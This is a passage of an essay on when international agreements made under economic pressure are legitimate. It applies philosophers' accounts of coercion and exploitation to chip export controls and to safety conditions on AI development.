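The philosopher Thomas Christiano sets a stricter standard than the absence of unlawful threats. In papers from around 2010 onward, he defended state consent as a source of legitimacy for international institutions, provided that governments represent their people and negotiate under fair conditions. Force and fraud make the conditions unfair, and so does a very large difference in bargaining power, because the stronger side can then get most of what it wants by threatening to walk away.

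If a valid agreement requires some equality of power between the states, Malaysia's 2025 agreement with the United States would be doubtful even had the tariffs been lawful and Malaysia been able to refuse. The United States buys a substantial share of Malaysia's exports but sends only a tiny share of its own to Malaysia. It is harder to say how equal two states must be, because hardly any two have the same power and a strict standard would cast doubt on most treaties in force.

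Montesquieu, by contrast, wrote in 1748 that princes always either force others or are forced themselves, so a prince who complains about a treaty he had to sign is complaining about his natural condition. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel was slightly milder. He argued that nearly every loser signs a peace treaty out of fear, so no peace would be safe if states could use fear as an excuse to break it, but he allowed a possible exception for terms so oppressive that they don't deserve to be called a peace.

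Even the losing side in a war can benefit from being able to make a binding promise. Suppose it loses 10 for each month of fighting, and the winner would stop in return for a promise that leaves the loser 30 worse off. If the loser can't bind itself, the winner has a reason to fight on until it can take what it wants. After four more months, the loser would have lost 40 and still have no peace. Similarly, a government that has imposed a tariff might refuse to lift it in exchange for a promise that the other state could cancel the next day.

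That is a strong argument for enforcing agreements that end a conflict which would have happened anyway. It is weaker when one side started the conflict to get the agreement. If a government can impose a tariff, lift it in exchange for an export control and hold the other state to the agreement, it has a good reason to impose another tariff next year. Governments accepted this point about war when they adopted Article 52, which gives up some chances of settlement so that states have less to gain from aggression.

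Economic pressure is harder to deal with this way because much of it is legitimate, and a rule against all of it would stop many fair bargains. The best compromise is probably to let agreements made under such pressure bind for a limited time, with a right to leave on reasonable notice. A state bound by one remains free to criticise it or ask for better terms. There can be good reason to enforce an agreement even if the stronger side behaved badly.

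Christiano also limits states' right to refuse. He regards some aims, such as preventing catastrophic climate change, as morally mandatory. In his view, a state that won't cooperate on these owes the others a good reason, such as unfair terms. If it has none, they may put pressure on it.

### The defence from catastrophic risk

Safety rules for AI may belong with these mandatory aims, because an accident in one country could harm people everywhere. Suppose a government lets its developers release a model that helps amateurs to make a dangerous pathogen. The disease would not stay within its borders. A supplier that withholds chips until the government adopts safety rules could defend itself as follows:

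1. a state must not let people on its territory seriously endanger other countries;
2. developers who build very capable AI without adequate safety rules do so;
3. the state therefore owes other countries those rules;
4. it has no right to receive chips for the dangerous work while it refuses to adopt them.

International law supports the first premise. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a smelter in British Columbia. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The second premise needs evidence about particular models and rules, and a model's dangers are much harder to measure than fumes.

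If both premises hold, the moral baseline changes. In the chip example, the established customer stood at 100, and its moral baseline was also 100 if the supplier had promised full supply. Suppose the supplier now asks for a safety rule that would leave the customer 15 worse off, and 20 of the customer's 100 comes from training very large models without such a rule. A promise to supply chips doesn't give the customer a right to use them to endanger others, so its moral baseline falls to 80. If it adopts the rule, it can keep training its models and ends up at 85.

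| Penalty for refusing | Position after refusing | Verdict on a moral baseline of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No chips for very large models | 80 | Offer |
| No chips for very large models, and a tariff that costs 10 | 70 | Threat |
| No advanced chips at all | 40 | Threat |

The customer is better off accepting under any of the three penalties, so the mildest is enough. The other two take away things the customer still has a claim to, such as chips for its hospitals.

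A grave danger might justify even those harsher penalties by overriding the customer's claims, much as the police officer may threaten to shoot the gunman. The supplier has to argue this separately, by showing that the danger is serious enough and that a milder penalty would fail. On Garnett's account, an agreement obtained this way could still be binding, because the supplier wouldn't be threatening any rights the customer still has once everything relevant is weighed.

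### What the defence has to show

The huge losses that a disaster might cause make this defence powerful and easy to abuse. Suppose that a disaster would cost other countries 100,000 on the same scale. The safety rule costs 15, so it is worth having if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than:

15 / 100,000 = 0.015%

If a disaster's harm is valued at 100,000, an official who thinks the rule lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points will value the rule at 100, while one who thinks the reduction is 0.001 points will value it at only 1. Experts could honestly hold either view, and a government that wants the rule for other reasons can pick the higher figure. The government therefore needs evidence that outsiders can examine, and shouldn't rely on the size of the imagined disaster.

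The proposer also has to take the danger seriously at home. A government that lets its own developers take risks it forbids abroad is at least partly seeking an advantage. In its AI Action Plan, the White House complained about burdensome international rules for AI, so it would have had trouble demanding strict safety rules from others. Its chip controls are mainly meant to keep advanced technology from China's army, and some US allies recognise that danger too. But this doesn't show that every Chinese developer who wants chips is endangering the world.

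A real danger justifies only the demands that reduce it. If the danger is models that help people make pathogens, a supplier can ask for tests before release, but it can't use the same reason to ask for lower tariffs on its cars. The Dutch raised this kind of objection to the MATCH Act, saying that it covers technologies that can't make AI chips. Malaysia's promise to align with all American unilateral export controls would be very hard to defend as a safety measure, since many of those controls have nothing to do with AI.

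The easiest way to tell whether the penalty is related to the danger is to imagine that the state refuses and the supplier carries out its threat. If the supplier withholds chips for very large models, the state will struggle to train them, so other countries are safer even without an agreement. If it puts a tariff on the state's furniture, some carpenters lose their jobs but the unsafe training continues, so the tariff can protect people only by making the government give in.

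Restrictions on advanced chips do well on this test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states without certified AI rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. He assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power, and concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if this is wrong. If developers could build dangerous models with a few hundred ordinary chips, a ban on advanced chips would mostly hurt other users.

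A penalty unrelated to AI may sometimes be the only peaceful one available. A country that makes its own chips won't be moved by a chip ban, but it may care about its exports. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state injured by another state's breach of international law can suspend some of its own obligations towards that state, including unrelated ones, to make it comply. It must normally ask the other state to comply first, keep its response proportionate and stop once the other state complies. A tariff could therefore be justified in principle, but it should require stronger evidence of the danger than a chip ban would, because it doesn't directly reduce the danger and it harms people who didn't cause it.

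Another problem is who decides whether the danger exists. John Locke thought people need a government partly because they can't be trusted to judge their own disputes. The United States licenses chip exports and is also home to companies that profit when foreign competitors slow down. Even a scrupulous American official would have trouble convincing Malaysia that those profits had played no part in his decision. Belfield would have an International AI Agency certify states. Arbitrators chosen by both sides could also do it.

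But a dangerous training run could be over before independent judges meet. A supplier could withhold chips provisionally, as long as it accepted a quick review and paid compensation if the judges disagreed. Existing law makes a state responsible if it punishes another for a breach that never happened, but a powerful country has little reason to worry about this unless someone can force it to pay compensation.

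### Obeying a justified threat

Even when a threat is fully justified, a state's compliance with it doesn't show that the state agrees with the rule. Garnett describes a man who often drinks and drives, and who stops only because a new law threatens him with a fair penalty. The government doesn't violate his rights by threatening him, but nobody would take his sober driving as evidence that he supports the law, and he may always object to it. Similarly, a government that adopts safety rules to get chips may still object to the rules.

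Garnett adds that coercion can be bad for someone even when it doesn't wrong him, because he has to live under another person's will. Garnett is writing about human lives, and states don't flourish or suffer as people do. Still, citizens may reasonably mind if foreign officials decide their laws, and a supplier should count that as a drawback of its policy even when the policy is right.

Consent and justification also support a rule for different lengths of time. One state might freely agree to a ten-year limit on large models, while another adopts it only because of a justified threat. If researchers show five years later that the models are harmless, the first state still has a reason to keep its promise until the others agree to change it, because they may have planned around it. The second was obliged to comply only because of the danger, so its only remaining reason to comply is the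 penalty.

A supplier that relies on a justified threat can't answer later complaints by saying "you agreed". It has to keep showing that the danger is real and that the rule reduces it. A sensible supplier would publish its evidence, set review dates and drop the rule when the reasons for it no longer hold.

A government may also want penalties that apply to itself, because it is willing to follow a safety rule only if its rivals have to follow it too. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin called such arrangements "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". If a state freely voted for the penalties, its vote gives the rule some authority even when the state later obeys reluctantly. A supplier that sets the penalties on its own can't claim that authority.

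### Exploitation without coercion

A supplier can treat a state unfairly without threatening it. Garnett describes a man in extreme poverty who accepts 1,000 dollars for a kidney, far below the market price, from a buyer who did nothing to make him poor. By a rights-based test, the buyer makes an offer rather than a threat, because the man has no right to the buyer's money, though many people call this coercion. Exploitation fits the case best, because the buyer takes unfair advantage of the man's poverty, even though the man prefers the money to his kidney.

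Alan Wertheimer, who gave the two-part test for coercion, argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that someone can exploit another person through a deal that is voluntary and benefits them both. The deal is unfair because of how it divides the benefit. Suppose advanced chips would raise a poor country's welfare from 40 to 90, but the only supplier asks for concessions that would lower it by 45. The country accepts and ends up at 45, a gain of 5. If two suppliers had competed for its business, the concessions might have lowered its welfare by only 10, and it would have ended up at 80.

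Wertheimer suggested that a fair price is roughly what a competitive market would produce. This standard works better for ordinary goods than for AI controls, because there is no market price for excluding Chinese companies from a country's data centres. And if every supplier demanded safety rules because the danger was real, those rules shouldn't be weakened by competition. The comparison is still useful for judging extra conditions that a supplier can get only because its customers have no alternative.

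If the supplier had offered nothing, the country would have stayed at 40 and nobody would have accused the supplier of exploitation. Some philosophers conclude that an unfair deal which benefits both sides can't be worse than no deal. Others reply that people take on duties when they choose to deal with each other. An employer, for example, doesn't have to hire anyone but must pay the workers he does hire decently. This reply is more convincing when the supplier could easily have asked for less than when better terms for the country would have made the sale not worthwhile for the supplier.

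Exploitation also calls for a different remedy than coercion. Cancelling an agreement can help a coerced state if the threat is also withdrawn, but it would send the poor country back to 40. Shorter commitments, a chance to renegotiate, and a second supplier would usually help more. Other governments might provide a second supplier if they cared about the unfairness.

Coercion doesn't always involve exploitation. A supplier might threaten a reckless government into adopting a safety rule that mostly protects that country's own citizens, and gain nothing from it. But the two often occur together, because when a government has no alternative, the supplier can both threaten it effectively and ask for more. A poor country may then accept unfair terms along with a valuable safety rule, and a later government that rejects those terms may drop the rule as well.
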